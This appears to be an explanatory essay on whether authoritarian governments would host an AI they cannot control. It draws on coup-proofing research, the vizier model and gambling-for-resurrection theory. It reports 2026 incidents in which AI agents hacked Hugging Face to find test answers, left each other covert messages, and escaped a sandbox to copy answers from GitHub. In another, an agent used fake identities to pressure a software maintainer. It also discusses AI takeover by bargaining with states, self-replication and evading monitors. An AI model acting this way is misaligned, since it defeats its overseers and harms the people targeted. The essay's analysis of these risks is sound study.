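# Would authoritarian regimes host an AI they cannot control?

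## What hosting an uncontrolled AI would mean

Companies and governments now plan for the possibility that people lose control of an advanced AI system. Much of that planning covers how the company that built the system would notice the problem and switch the system off. But an AI that its developers could no longer stop would still run on physical computers in some country, and that country's government could seize the machines, overlook them or protect them. People who write about AI risk disagree about what the government would do in an authoritarian regime, where voters cannot remove their leaders in free elections. Some expect it to refuse to host the AI, because such regimes depend on control. Others expect a ruler who is losing a war or fears a coup to accept whatever help the AI offers. Still others think there is no general answer, since the same regimes have shut out some technologies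 and rushed to adopt others.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An *uncontrolled AI* is an AI agent that no person or organisation can reliably direct, correct or shut down, and *loss of control* is the point at which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A *host* is a state that knowingly gives an uncontrolled AI computers, power, network access or protection. This excludes a government that hasn't noticed an AI on its servers, but it is unclear whether it excludes one whose officials suspect an AI is there and prefer not to look.

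None of these definitions mentions harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, instead defines a "potentially rogue AI" by the catastrophe it could cause. Hosting an uncontrolled AI is thinkable only because it might be useful to a government for years. Bengio's account of autonomy still applies, however. An autonomous system sets its own goals, possibly as steps towards a goal that people gave it. So an agent can become uncontrolled while still pursuing the task its operators set.

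### Agents outside their limits in 2026

That is roughly what happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion into part of its production systems that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced, and had broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

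OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, gives a longer account. It attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The model's agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but during training in May, agents had already found ways to leave one another messages and get online. One team at OpenAI saw some of this late that month, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the messages, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board running. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the activity. By then the agents also had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

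*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems. METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads the team at rival company Anthropic that looks for dangerous behaviour in models, called the episode "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

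The AI in this incident was uncontrolled only in part and for a limited time. For days OpenAI neither directed the agents nor stopped them, and its one attempted repair did not last. The failure was in noticing the problem, because staff could shut the agents down once they understood what was happening. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model. It also described the agents as fixed on a narrow testing goal, which is very different from seeking a government's protection.

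The August case is milder and more disputed. The American firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The test used software that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes freely available. On 7 August The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) carried a report that K3 had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, but misleadingly described the sandbox as AISI's. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), reported that the institute rejected Frontier's account as inaccurate and irresponsible and blamed the firm's set-up, while Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, covers the same dispute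 in English. The Chinese headline ends with the question of whether this was a loss of control or a loophole in the test, and its term for loss of control, 失控, is the one that Chinese policy documents use.

Nobody disputes that K3 found it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and copied the answers from there. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) points out that it attacked no one. On the evidence, K3 used access that had been left open. K3 matters for hosting because its weights are public. OpenAI could restrict access to its research model, but Moonshot cannot recall every copy of K3. Any government with enough chips can run a copy today, though it would not be hosting an uncontrolled AI as long as its engineers could turn the copy off.

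A third case may bear more closely on how an AI would deal with a state. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking exercise in late July that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. The activity began three days before the testers discovered it, and they then contained it within about an hour. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent believed the whole exercise was fictional, but no one had told it to deceive anybody. An official who received an offer from an AI would therefore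 have reason to consider that the offer might be deceptive.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

No state is known to have hosted an uncontrolled AI. In the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, the people responsible for the agents also controlled the computers they ran on, and used that control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article published in The Straits Times, mentions both the OpenAI agents and K3 but does not name any government that hosted such a system. Claims about who would host an uncontrolled AI are therefore inferences from how AI agents behave and how regimes have behaved towards other things.

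### What the two sides could exchange

The idea of a bargain between an AI and a government predates these incidents. In a 2023 interview, the researcher Carl Shulman described ways AI systems might take power from humans. One was to "offer tech and other advantages to collaborating countries", according to the summary published with the interview (Patel 2023, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*). Shulman suggested judging an AI's leverage by assuming that it plays power politics at least as well as effective human politicians do. Shulman also placed cyberattacks early in a takeover, and said that by the time an AI controlled a state or territory, it would already have done a great deal that it was not supposed to do (Patel 2023). In that scenario, an AI turns to a government after escaping human control, or to complete its escape.

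A host could supply four things:

- **Chips.** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that national power will come to depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. An AI's own reach would depend on chips in the same way. The three want to keep advanced chips away from terrorist groups and "small pariah states", so some of the regimes with most reason to bargain may have little hardware to bargain with.
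- **Electricity.** Bengio puts the draw of a cluster of 10,000 chips, of the kind that trained the leading language models when he wrote, on the order of a million watts. An AI could perhaps steal that in scraps from many owners. A government could provide it steadily and in one place.
- **Network access.** Without it an agent can neither earn money nor gather information abroad. Nor can it copy itself elsewhere.
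- **Legal and military protection.** After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. As the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, the bill would oblige large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. An order of that kind would have little force in a data centre on a hostile state's soil.

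Protecting the AI could be the hardest part of hosting it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state, and that rivals may sabotage dangerous AI projects through cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centres. Their argument concerns countries racing to build such a system, but a country sheltering one that had already escaped would presumably give its rivals at least as strong a reason to strike.

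In return the host might get hacking, weapons research, intelligence and money. Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that advanced AI could make possible, including a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure, new kinds of drone, and ways to find submarines and mobile missile launchers that now survive by staying hidden. They also suggest that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, the benefit that most obviously addresses a dictator's worries. Money could come from theft or from ordinary work, since many capable agents would amount to a skilled workforce. But these benefits assume that the state owns and commands the AI. A ruler hosting an uncontrolled AI would have only its promise to provide them, and no sure way to enforce that promise.

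The regime should also compare the AI it is offered with the models it can download for free. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, rated K3, one of these downloadable models, significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American model reached step 28.5, according to 每日经济新闻. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. These figures date from July, but at any date an uncontrolled AI is worth a risk to a host only to the extent that it outperforms the models the host can download and control.

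An AI may be uncontrolled even if its host owns the chips and the power station and can shut them down. Bengio notes that an AI could replicate itself on any number of computers it can access, so it might keep running elsewhere after the host shut down its own data centre. A model that hides its behaviour could also leave officials believing they can shut it down when they no longer can. And a government that has come to rely on the AI for its defences may decide that shutting it down would do too much damage, even if it still can.

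A regime could also host an AI that it built itself. Bengio expects that armed forces preparing for cyberwar may find that they get stronger agents by giving them more autonomy. A regime could lose control of a system in this way and then decide to keep it running. A ruler might find it easier to drift into this than to make a deal with an AI from abroad.

### Who would decide, and what "control" means to them

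Authoritarian regimes differ in who would have to agree to host an uncontrolled AI. In a party-led regime, such as China, a ruling party chooses the leaders, fills the offices and outlives any one leader. In a military regime, such as Myanmar after the 2021 coup, a group of officers governs. In a personalist regime, one leader makes the main decisions, with little constraint from the party or army, if they exist. Russia under Vladimir Putin is the usual example. Some regimes mix these types. North Korea has a ruling party and an enormous army, but the Kim family decides. For hosting, the types probably differ in how many people could say no. A party leadership would normally have to consult ministries, security organs and technical advisers, any of whom might object. A personalist ruler could decide with a few confidants, and would weigh his own survival in office at least as much as the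 country's safety. These are inferences from how the regimes work, since nobody has observed one making this choice.

People on both sides of the argument say that these regimes care about control, but they do not always mean the same thing. One meaning is control of what the public reads, which includes censorship and, for AI, *content rules*, the laws and standards on what an AI system may say to the public. A second is control of officials and soldiers, which a ruler maintains through appointments, informers, purges and *coup-proofing*, the measures that stop his own army and security services from overthrowing him. A third is control of machines, which is whether a person can direct an AI system, correct it and stop it. The terms "throttle", "suspend" and "shut down" in the American kill-switch bill refer to this third meaning.

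A regime can have one kind of control over an AI without the others. A chatbot might refuse every forbidden political question and still escape a test environment once it has tools. An agent that stops as soon as an operator tells it to might write things that would get a newspaper editor imprisoned. The methods regimes use to control people also do not transfer easily to AI. Fear of arrest, a pension and a family within reach of the police keep a general in line, but a ruler has no obvious equivalent to hold over software.

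The dispute is over whether a regime that is strict with the public and its own officials would also be strict about AI. It might be, if it is strict because it tolerates no power it does not command. But perhaps it polices speech and watches its officers because uprisings and coups can topple rulers. In that case, a ruler could tolerate an AI that nobody controls if it seemed to make an uprising or a coup less likely, and even the most thorough censorship would be poor evidence that he would refuse it.

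## The case that controlling regimes would refuse

Authoritarian regimes get much of their obedience by frightening people, and nobody knows how to frighten software. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari builds an argument on this in *Nexus* (2024), a history of how societies organise information. He imagines a chatbot on the Russian internet that calls the invasion of Ukraine a war. The Kremlin insists on "special military operation" and has prosecuted people for saying "war". Its security services can jail a journalist who says it or threaten the journalist's family, but they can't do either to a chatbot. They could block the chatbot or pursue the people who made it, but Harari expects that to be much harder than disciplining human users.

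The example is weaker evidence about hosting than it looks, because it concerns control of what the public reads. Censors rarely need to intimidate software, since they can have it removed. A Chinese web platform once pulled a chatbot for saying that its Chinese dream, Xi Jinping's slogan for national revival, was to live in America, according to South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*. Officials who can have a program deleted control it in the sense that matters for hosting, whatever it has written. But a state could not rely on deleting an uncontrolled AI, or on intimidating it as it does people.

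Harari's second argument fits the case better. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he says an autocrat's greatest fear is a subordinate who grows more powerful than he is and whom he does not know how to control. Generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. A dictator who relies on a very capable AI takes on this kind of subordinate, and Harari thinks it could easily make him its puppet. Dictatorships also lack the independent courts and free press that might correct a mistake at the centre, so an AI's errors could go uncorrected.

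Harari is advising dictators, though, and doesn't predict that they will listen. His message to rulers such as Vladimir Putin is "Don't rush to embrace AI", which they would hardly need if they were certain to refuse AI. His warning is also about AI that a dictator owns and believes he controls. Extending it to AI that no one controls is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the dictator would lack control from the start.

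### Whether the Chinese Communist Party would accept a rival

Max Tegmark told CNBC in 2024 that China has little incentive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can outsmart humans. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has called for a pause in advanced AI development. In the interview, which Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) reprints, he argued that the Chinese government would have reason to avoid AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants to stay in control. A government that would not build AGI for fear of losing control would presumably also refuse to host an AI that someone else had already lost control of.

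Tegmark's evidence was a story from Elon Musk. In 2023 Musk told senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence would run China in place of the Party. In Tegmark's retelling, the officials reacted very strongly, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month. Musk's own account, reported by the South China Morning Post, is more cautious. He thought the warning had "resonated". The timing doesn't support Tegmark's version, because the Chinese internet regulator had published draft rules on generative AI in April and Musk was in China at the end of May. The officials may still have been alarmed, but the only evidence is Musk's impression of a meeting.

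Statements from inside the Party are better evidence. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence agency, reportedly warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power (The News International, *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact*, 2026). An official could give that warning about political stability while worrying only about what people might do with AI. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further, describing an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's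 own view rather than a change of policy.

The Party has also accepted economic damage to cut down a rival. When Jack Ma's financial company Ant Group grew too powerful, regulators stopped its stock-market flotation and forced it to restructure, and Ma in effect went into hiding. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) describes this as part of a wider expansion of regulation, which it blames for a collapse in Chinese venture capital. Yuan-denominated funds raised $125 billion in 2017 and $5.38 billion in 2024. Regulation can't have been the only cause, but the leadership did tolerate the damage. It might well see an AI it couldn't control as a far more dangerous rival than Ma. But regulators could act against Ma because his company had offices, licences and investors inside China. The episode is therefore good evidence that the Party removes rivals when it can, but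 weaker evidence that it would never let one in.

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, rejected Tegmark's forecast in the same CNBC article. She pointed out that people had once wrongly predicted that the Party's fear of losing power would hold back the internet in China. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, likewise concludes that the Chinese leadership now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary.

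Schaefer has the better argument on whether China would try to build AGI. But Schaefer also expected Beijing to set up a regulatory system limiting what AGI may do within China, and a government that insists on such limits has a reason to turn away an AI that can ignore them. A state may race to build powerful AI because it expects to control the result, whereas a state hosting an AI it cannot control would know that it lacks that control. Tegmark could therefore be wrong about whether China would build AGI but right about whether it would host such an AI.

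Tegmark's reasoning, however, applies to governments in general, not only to dictatorships. At a conference in Lisbon, he predicted that the American and Chinese governments would both impose safety standards to avoid losing power, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. He also told CNBC that the two countries would then want a guarantee that North Korea was not building AGI, which suggests he doesn't expect every dictatorship to hold back on its own. If authoritarian rulers have a special reason to refuse an AI they can't control, it must come from how they hold and lose power.

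### Insiders and able advisers

Dictators who are forced from power usually lose it to people they work with. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. That excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Svolik could establish how 303 of them fell.

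| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls the 205 removals coups, but he uses the word for action by anyone inside the regime, including civilians, so it covers Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Coups still outnumber the other endings when leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded.

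Svolik traces the pattern partly to the lack of an independent authority to enforce deals between a dictator and his allies. Each side can only threaten the other, ultimately with violence. A deal between a ruler and an AI would also have no independent enforcer, and a ruler who had risen through such a regime would know that unenforceable promises are unreliable.

Some dictators have less to fear from insiders than these figures suggest. Svolik calls dictators "established autocrats" once they have so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke. For such a ruler, an uncontrolled AI might be the first serious rival in decades, which is a reason to keep it out, but nobody around him could stop him from letting it in.

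*Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011), explains why a ruler might turn down an able adviser even with no reason to doubt the adviser's character. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes theirs as the first model of the *loyalty-competence trade-off* in autocracies, the problem that a ruler's ablest subordinates are also the most dangerous. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, written by one of the pair for The Moscow Times in 2013, calls it a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but often no use for precise forecasts.

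The reasoning goes in steps:

1. A ruler hires an adviser, the vizier of the title, whose help he needs to stay in power.
2. A challenger appears, who may be strong or weak, and offers the adviser a reward for changing sides.
3. The adviser estimates the challenger's strength. A competent adviser does this more accurately.
4. If the adviser defects to a strong challenger, the ruler falls and the adviser collects the reward. If the challenger turns out to be weak, the ruler survives and punishes the adviser.

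A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a competent adviser is dangerous to the ruler. Suppose three challengers in ten are strong. Loyalty is worth 2 to the adviser, backing a winner is worth 10, and backing a loser is worth −10. If the adviser thinks the challenger will win with probability q, betrayal is worth 10q − 10(1 − q), which is more than 2 only when q is above 0.6. An adviser with no judgement puts every challenger at 0.3 and stays loyal. An adviser with perfect judgement betrays the ruler in the three cases out of ten where the challenger is strong, which are exactly the cases in which betrayal is fatal. If the adviser is equally accurate about strong and weak challengers, that accuracy must exceed about 78 per cent before a challenger who looks strong is worth backing.

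A less competent subordinate is worse at spotting plots against the ruler. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators accept this loss and choose mediocre but loyal people. Promising money to competent people doesn't secure their loyalty, because the ruler may not keep his promise, and threats work only if he survives to carry them out.

An uncontrolled AI looks like the most capable and most dangerous vizier of all. Many of the abilities that would make it worth hosting, such as forecasting, hacking and reading other people's intentions, would also help it judge when to change sides. Harari's point about terror adds to the danger, because a ruler may be unable to punish an AI. In general, an adviser gains by betraying the ruler when q, the adviser's estimate of the challenger's chance of winning, is above (w + P) / (R + P), where w is the value of loyalty, R the reward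 for backing a winner and P the punishment for backing a loser. If the ruler cannot punish the AI at all, P is zero and the threshold in the example drops from 0.6 to 0.2. An adviser with no judgement gives every challenger a 0.3 chance, so even an incompetent AI would defect to any challenger who asked.

This extension to AI assumes that the AI wants something a challenger can offer. An AI might not want the office, money and safety that generals want. R would then be tiny and betrayal would never be worthwhile, which is roughly why some people expect AI to be a more loyal servant than any human. They may be right about an AI whose makers can inspect and correct it. But the ruler would have to guess at an uncontrolled AI's goals, and a richer state could probably offer it more chips. An uncontrolled AI might also try to take power without an offer from a challenger. Gehlbach and two colleagues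 are building on Egorov and Sonin with a model in which the subordinate can try to take the ruler's place himself.

If Egorov and Sonin are right, the rulers most afraid of a coup should be the most reluctant to host an AI they cannot control. Others expect these rulers to be the most willing, because they are desperate enough to accept an AI's help.

### Coup-proofing applied to software

Rulers who need able subordinates despite the danger they pose have found ways to live with them. In *Coup-Proofing*, James Quinlivan (1999) studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, three regimes that had become very hard to overthrow from within. Arab states had 55 attempted coups between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Then Hafez al-Asad seized power, and he was still in office when Quinlivan wrote, as was Saddam Hussein, who had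 become president of Iraq in 1979.

Quinlivan finds five elements that the three regimes share. They fill the posts that matter most in a coup with people tied to the ruler by family, ethnicity or religion. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis, and he married two of his daughters to important officials. They keep a parallel army, such as Iraq's Republican Guard, which has the same kind of equipment as the regular army but a separate chain of command to the ruler. They run several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watch the army and one another and report to the leadership independently. They encourage professional expertise in the regular army. Finally, they fund all of these measures.

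Syria and Iraq accepted serious limits on what their armed forces could do in order to guard against coups. In 1980, as Iraq was committing its Republican Guard brigade to the battle for the Iranian city of Khorramshahr, it sent one of the brigade's units back to the capital to protect the regime. A ruler who holds back some of his best troops in the middle of an invasion might well pass up an AI's help for the same reason. However, a loyal parallel force also let these rulers build a larger regular army with less fear of a coup. Whether such a ruler would refuse an AI he could not control therefore depends on whether similar safeguards would work on it.

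Fear works on people because they foresee punishment, and one arrest can silence many others who hear about it. The threat of a shutdown might work on an AI in a similar way. Almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown, so an AI might behave well to avoid one. But the threat is much weaker if the AI has copies running in other countries, because shutting down the copy in the ruler's data centre would take away only some of its computing power.

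A ruler would have more trouble finding hostages to control an AI than to control a person. Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, married into the families of defeated opponents, which let him keep watch on them. The closest equivalent for software might be to seize some of an AI's copies, but the ruler would not know whether the AI cared about them. His police could threaten the programmers instead, but programmers living abroad, in California for example, would be out of their reach.

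Rotation stops an officer from building a following. Saddam used party files on members' tribal ties to put trusted men in key positions and move those he doubted to marginal ones. Rotation should be easier with software, since engineers can restart an agent without its memory or give it a new job every morning. But when OpenAI accidentally wiped its agents' messages in July 2026, the loss held the agents back only briefly. Moving copies of the same model from post to post also achieves little, because they probably all have the same inclinations.

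The last resort is a purge, and Saddam began a massive one in the month after he became president. Executing a general gets rid of him, but deleting a model removes it only from the machines the regime can find and reach. Purges also depend on surprise, which would be hard to achieve against an AI that reads the ministry's email.

### Rival AI systems as watchers

Using rival security services to check each other might work better with AI. A regime could run several AI systems from different developers, have each report on the others, and give more chips to whichever exposed a plot. It wouldn't need to trust any of them, just as Asad did not need to trust any single intelligence chief. There is some evidence that counterbalancing, or setting forces against each other, works on people. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), using data from the Middle East and North Africa, found that the best defence against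 a coup depends on whether senior or lower-ranking officers are plotting it. They rate counterbalancing, which makes it harder for plotters to coordinate, among the more effective measures.

AI agents may find it much easier to coordinate than colonels plotting a coup. An officer who sounds out a colleague risks his life, so many plots presumably end before the first conversation. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together on a large scale before OpenAI's staff understood what they were doing. But those agents all came from one company, so the incident is poor evidence about systems with different training, which might be less inclined to help one another.

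Human watchers also have a stake in the ruler's survival. Saddam packed the Republican Guard with men from his home town, who could expect to suffer if he fell. An AI from another laboratory, used to watch the first, has no such stake unless the regime can create one. If the first AI offered the second a share of the chips, the second would face the same choice as the vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model, who can stay loyal to the ruler or accept a reward for betraying him.

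The regime could use a weaker model that it fully commands to watch the uncontrolled AI, but that model might miss what the stronger one was hiding. An equally capable watcher that the regime could not control would be a second danger. If the regime had a watcher that was both obedient and equally capable, it would have little reason to host the uncontrolled AI.

A defender of the idea can draw a good reply from Quinlivan. A parallel army only has to be strong enough to engage disloyal troops near the few places that matter, not to win a civil war against the regular army. Weak AI watchers, or soldiers without AI, could similarly guard the power supply, the cables out of the data centre and the channels that carry orders to the army, without understanding everything the AI does.

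Confinement could work for an AI that had never run outside the building, but not for one that was already running elsewhere when it approached the government, as an escaped AI looking for a protector may well be. Confinement would also rule out any help that depends on network access. The AI could still design weapons or analyse intelligence, so the case for refusal is weakest for a regime that wants only that kind of help and has engineers good enough to keep the AI isolated.

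Coup-proofing gives rulers only partial protection, even against people. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated measures can bring a series of coups to an end and buy rulers time, but that the risk of a coup remains high however long they stay in power. A ruler who relied on similar measures to contain an AI should probably expect no better. He might accept that if he only wanted a few more years in office.

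## The case that short-term advantage would win

A dictator who could lose power this year has little reason to worry about what an AI might do to him in three years. People who expect such rulers to accept an uncontrolled AI can grant that they are intelligent and careful about control. The prediction requires only that rulers put their own survival first and sometimes face dangers that look bigger than the AI.

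### Why losing leaders take risks

Political scientists call it *gambling for resurrection* when a leader takes a very risky step because he is otherwise likely to be defeated or removed. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses a leader who knows more than the citizens about how a foreign conflict is likely to go. The citizens remove him if the results are bad, but they can remove him only once. If he already expects to lose office over a small defeat, a large one would leave him little worse off, and a victory might save him. So he may fight on when the citizens would want him to stop if they knew what he knew.

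*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) presents a model in which leaders gamble even though everyone knows how the war is going, because their supporters cannot credibly promise to keep a leader who does badly. To stay in office, a leader needs the backing of more than half of a group called the "selectorate". If the group has n members and each backs him with probability s, his chance of staying in office is about Φ(√n × (s − ½)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

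As an invented example of what the formula implies, suppose 200 people matter and s is the leader's share of a disputed territory. If he expects to get 40 per cent of the territory, he has about an 8 per cent chance of keeping office. A coin toss between 80 per cent and nothing yields the same share on average but raises his chance of keeping office to about 50 per cent. Even a toss between 60 per cent and nothing, which is worse for the country on average, raises that chance to 46 per cent. A leader who already expects to get 60 per cent has a 92 per cent chance of keeping office and would turn down both tosses.

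Goemans and Fey test the idea on the decision by Germany's leaders, on 9 January 1917, to let submarines attack shipping around Britain without restriction. The leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the First World War, but they already expected to lose the war slowly. They had also refused political reform, so they had little except the spoils of victory to reward the population with, and they feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked what position he expected to be in by autumn without the submarines.

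The decision most resembles hosting an uncontrolled AI in its timing. The Germans calculated, correctly, that American troops would take a long time to reach France, and hoped to defeat Britain first. In the University of Rochester's *Why did the US enter World War I?*, Goemans called the decision a gamble "very likely to hurt them in the long run". The German leaders accepted a danger they could foresee in return for an immediate benefit, and the chancellor lost the argument against it partly because he had no better plan. A minister who objected to hosting an AI during a losing war could fail for the same reason.

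The comparison is limited because the German navy controlled its submarines. The danger came from how the Americans would respond, and Germany didn't have to worry that the submarines would turn on the Kaiser.

British leaders knew the submarines might be coming and still demanded terms they knew Germany would reject. In Goemans and Fey's model, the side that is ahead will sometimes offer enough to prevent a gamble, if the outcome matters more to its supporters than to the enemy's. A government that feared that a cornered rival was about to shelter an uncontrolled AI might have more reason to make such an offer than Britain had, because the AI could threaten that government directly. But the government would have to know about the plan in time.

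### Which rulers would gamble

Research on losing wars helps this side of the argument less than it first appears to, because full dictators are not the leaders who gamble most. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared what happened to the leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes after a defeat. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also be exiled, imprisoned or killed after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. They had little to gain by settling for a moderate loss, so they fought on, and wars with losing mixed regimes lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides.

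In this research, a mixed regime is one where several groups compete for power while much of the population has no access to it, as in Imperial Germany. According to the publisher's summary of *War and Punishment* (Goemans 2000), autocracies tend to withdraw from a war they are not winning so that internal enemies don't overthrow their leaders. Some dictators survive even very bad defeats. Gamal Abdel Nasser lost the 1967 war with Israel and still governed Egypt when he died three years later, as a Cato Institute article points out. A dictator who expects to survive a defeat has a good deal to lose by letting in an AI he cannot command.

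The argument is stronger for a ruler who fears his own officers. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) finds that about 8 per cent of leaders who left office by the normal rules of their country suffered exile, prison or death, against 80 per cent of those who left irregularly, for example in a coup. International conflict barely changed the risk of a regular removal but significantly changed the risk of an irregular one. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans 2010) finds that leaders make concessions more readily when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office is less dangerous.

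Idi Amin of Uganda is a more relevant example than the Kaiser, since he governed alone and his most urgent enemies were inside his own army. In 1978 he was purging his inner circle, and two of his best regiments revolted after his vice-president had a suspicious car accident. Amin crushed the revolt and sent soldiers into Tanzania to pursue the survivors. Goemans reports that contemporaries saw the invasion mainly as a way to deal with the threat from his own forces. The gamble failed, and Tanzanian troops helped drive him from power the next year.

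Whether a regime is authoritarian is less informative than whether its ruler thinks he is about to fall, and what he thinks will happen to him if he does. This can be reconciled with Egorov and Sonin's model, which it seems to contradict, because a frightened ruler has more reason both to fear a capable AI and to want its help. His choice depends on which effect is larger.

### When the same ruler refuses and accepts

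Suppose a ruler's risk of losing power over the next year is p without the AI, and his risk from the same threats is r with its help. Let a be the extra risk that the AI itself brings him down, by turning on him or by provoking a foreign attack. If the risks are independent, he keeps power with probability 1 − p if he refuses the AI and (1 − r)(1 − a) if he accepts it. Accepting therefore improves his chance of keeping power only if a is below (p − r) / (1 − r).

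The figures in the table are invented. The last two rows show what happens if the AI's own risk is 10 per cent.

| | Quiet year | Losing war |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing power without the AI | 5% | 40% |
| Risk from the same threats with the AI | 2% | 20% |
| Highest risk from the AI worth accepting | about 3.1% | 25% |
| Chance of keeping power if he refuses | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of keeping power if he accepts an AI with a 10% risk | about 88% | 72% |

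A ruler should refuse an AI he cannot control in a quiet year but accept the same AI in a war, even if he is no braver and hasn't changed his mind about control. Foreign governments would therefore learn little from years of refusals about what he would do in a crisis.

However, the risk a ruler should accept from the AI depends on how much of the danger it can remove, not on desperation alone. If the AI could cut the wartime risk only from 40 to 38 per cent, the ruler should tolerate no more than about a 3.2 per cent risk from it, almost the same as in the quiet year. An AI that is very good at hacking may not do much for an army that has run out of shells.

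The case for accepting also weakens if an open-weight model could do much of the same work. If such a model brought the wartime risk down to 25 per cent, the uncontrolled AI would lower it only from 25 to 20 per cent, and the highest risk worth accepting would drop from 25 per cent to 6.25 per cent. This is probably the most serious practical objection to the case for hosting.

The calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly harm that comes later. Suppose the AI is harmless during the war year but has a 50 per cent chance of removing the ruler the year after, when his other risks are back to 5 per cent. His chance of surviving the first year is 80 per cent if he accepts the AI and 60 per cent if he refuses. Over both years, it is 38 per cent if he accepts and 57 per cent if he refuses. A ruler who looks two years ahead should therefore refuse. But a ruler with a 40 per cent chance of losing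 everything in the first year may find it hard to think about the second, and if he looks only to the end of the war, he would accept.

The ruler would also not know how risky the AI was. Uncertainty alone need not deter him. If he thought risks of 5 and 35 per cent were equally likely, the average would be 20 per cent, which is low enough for him to accept in the war. But he has no past cases on which to base either figure, and some of his information would come from an AI with a reason to understate the risk. Most of his advisers would have reasons to overstate it, since an AI that could do their jobs would threaten them.

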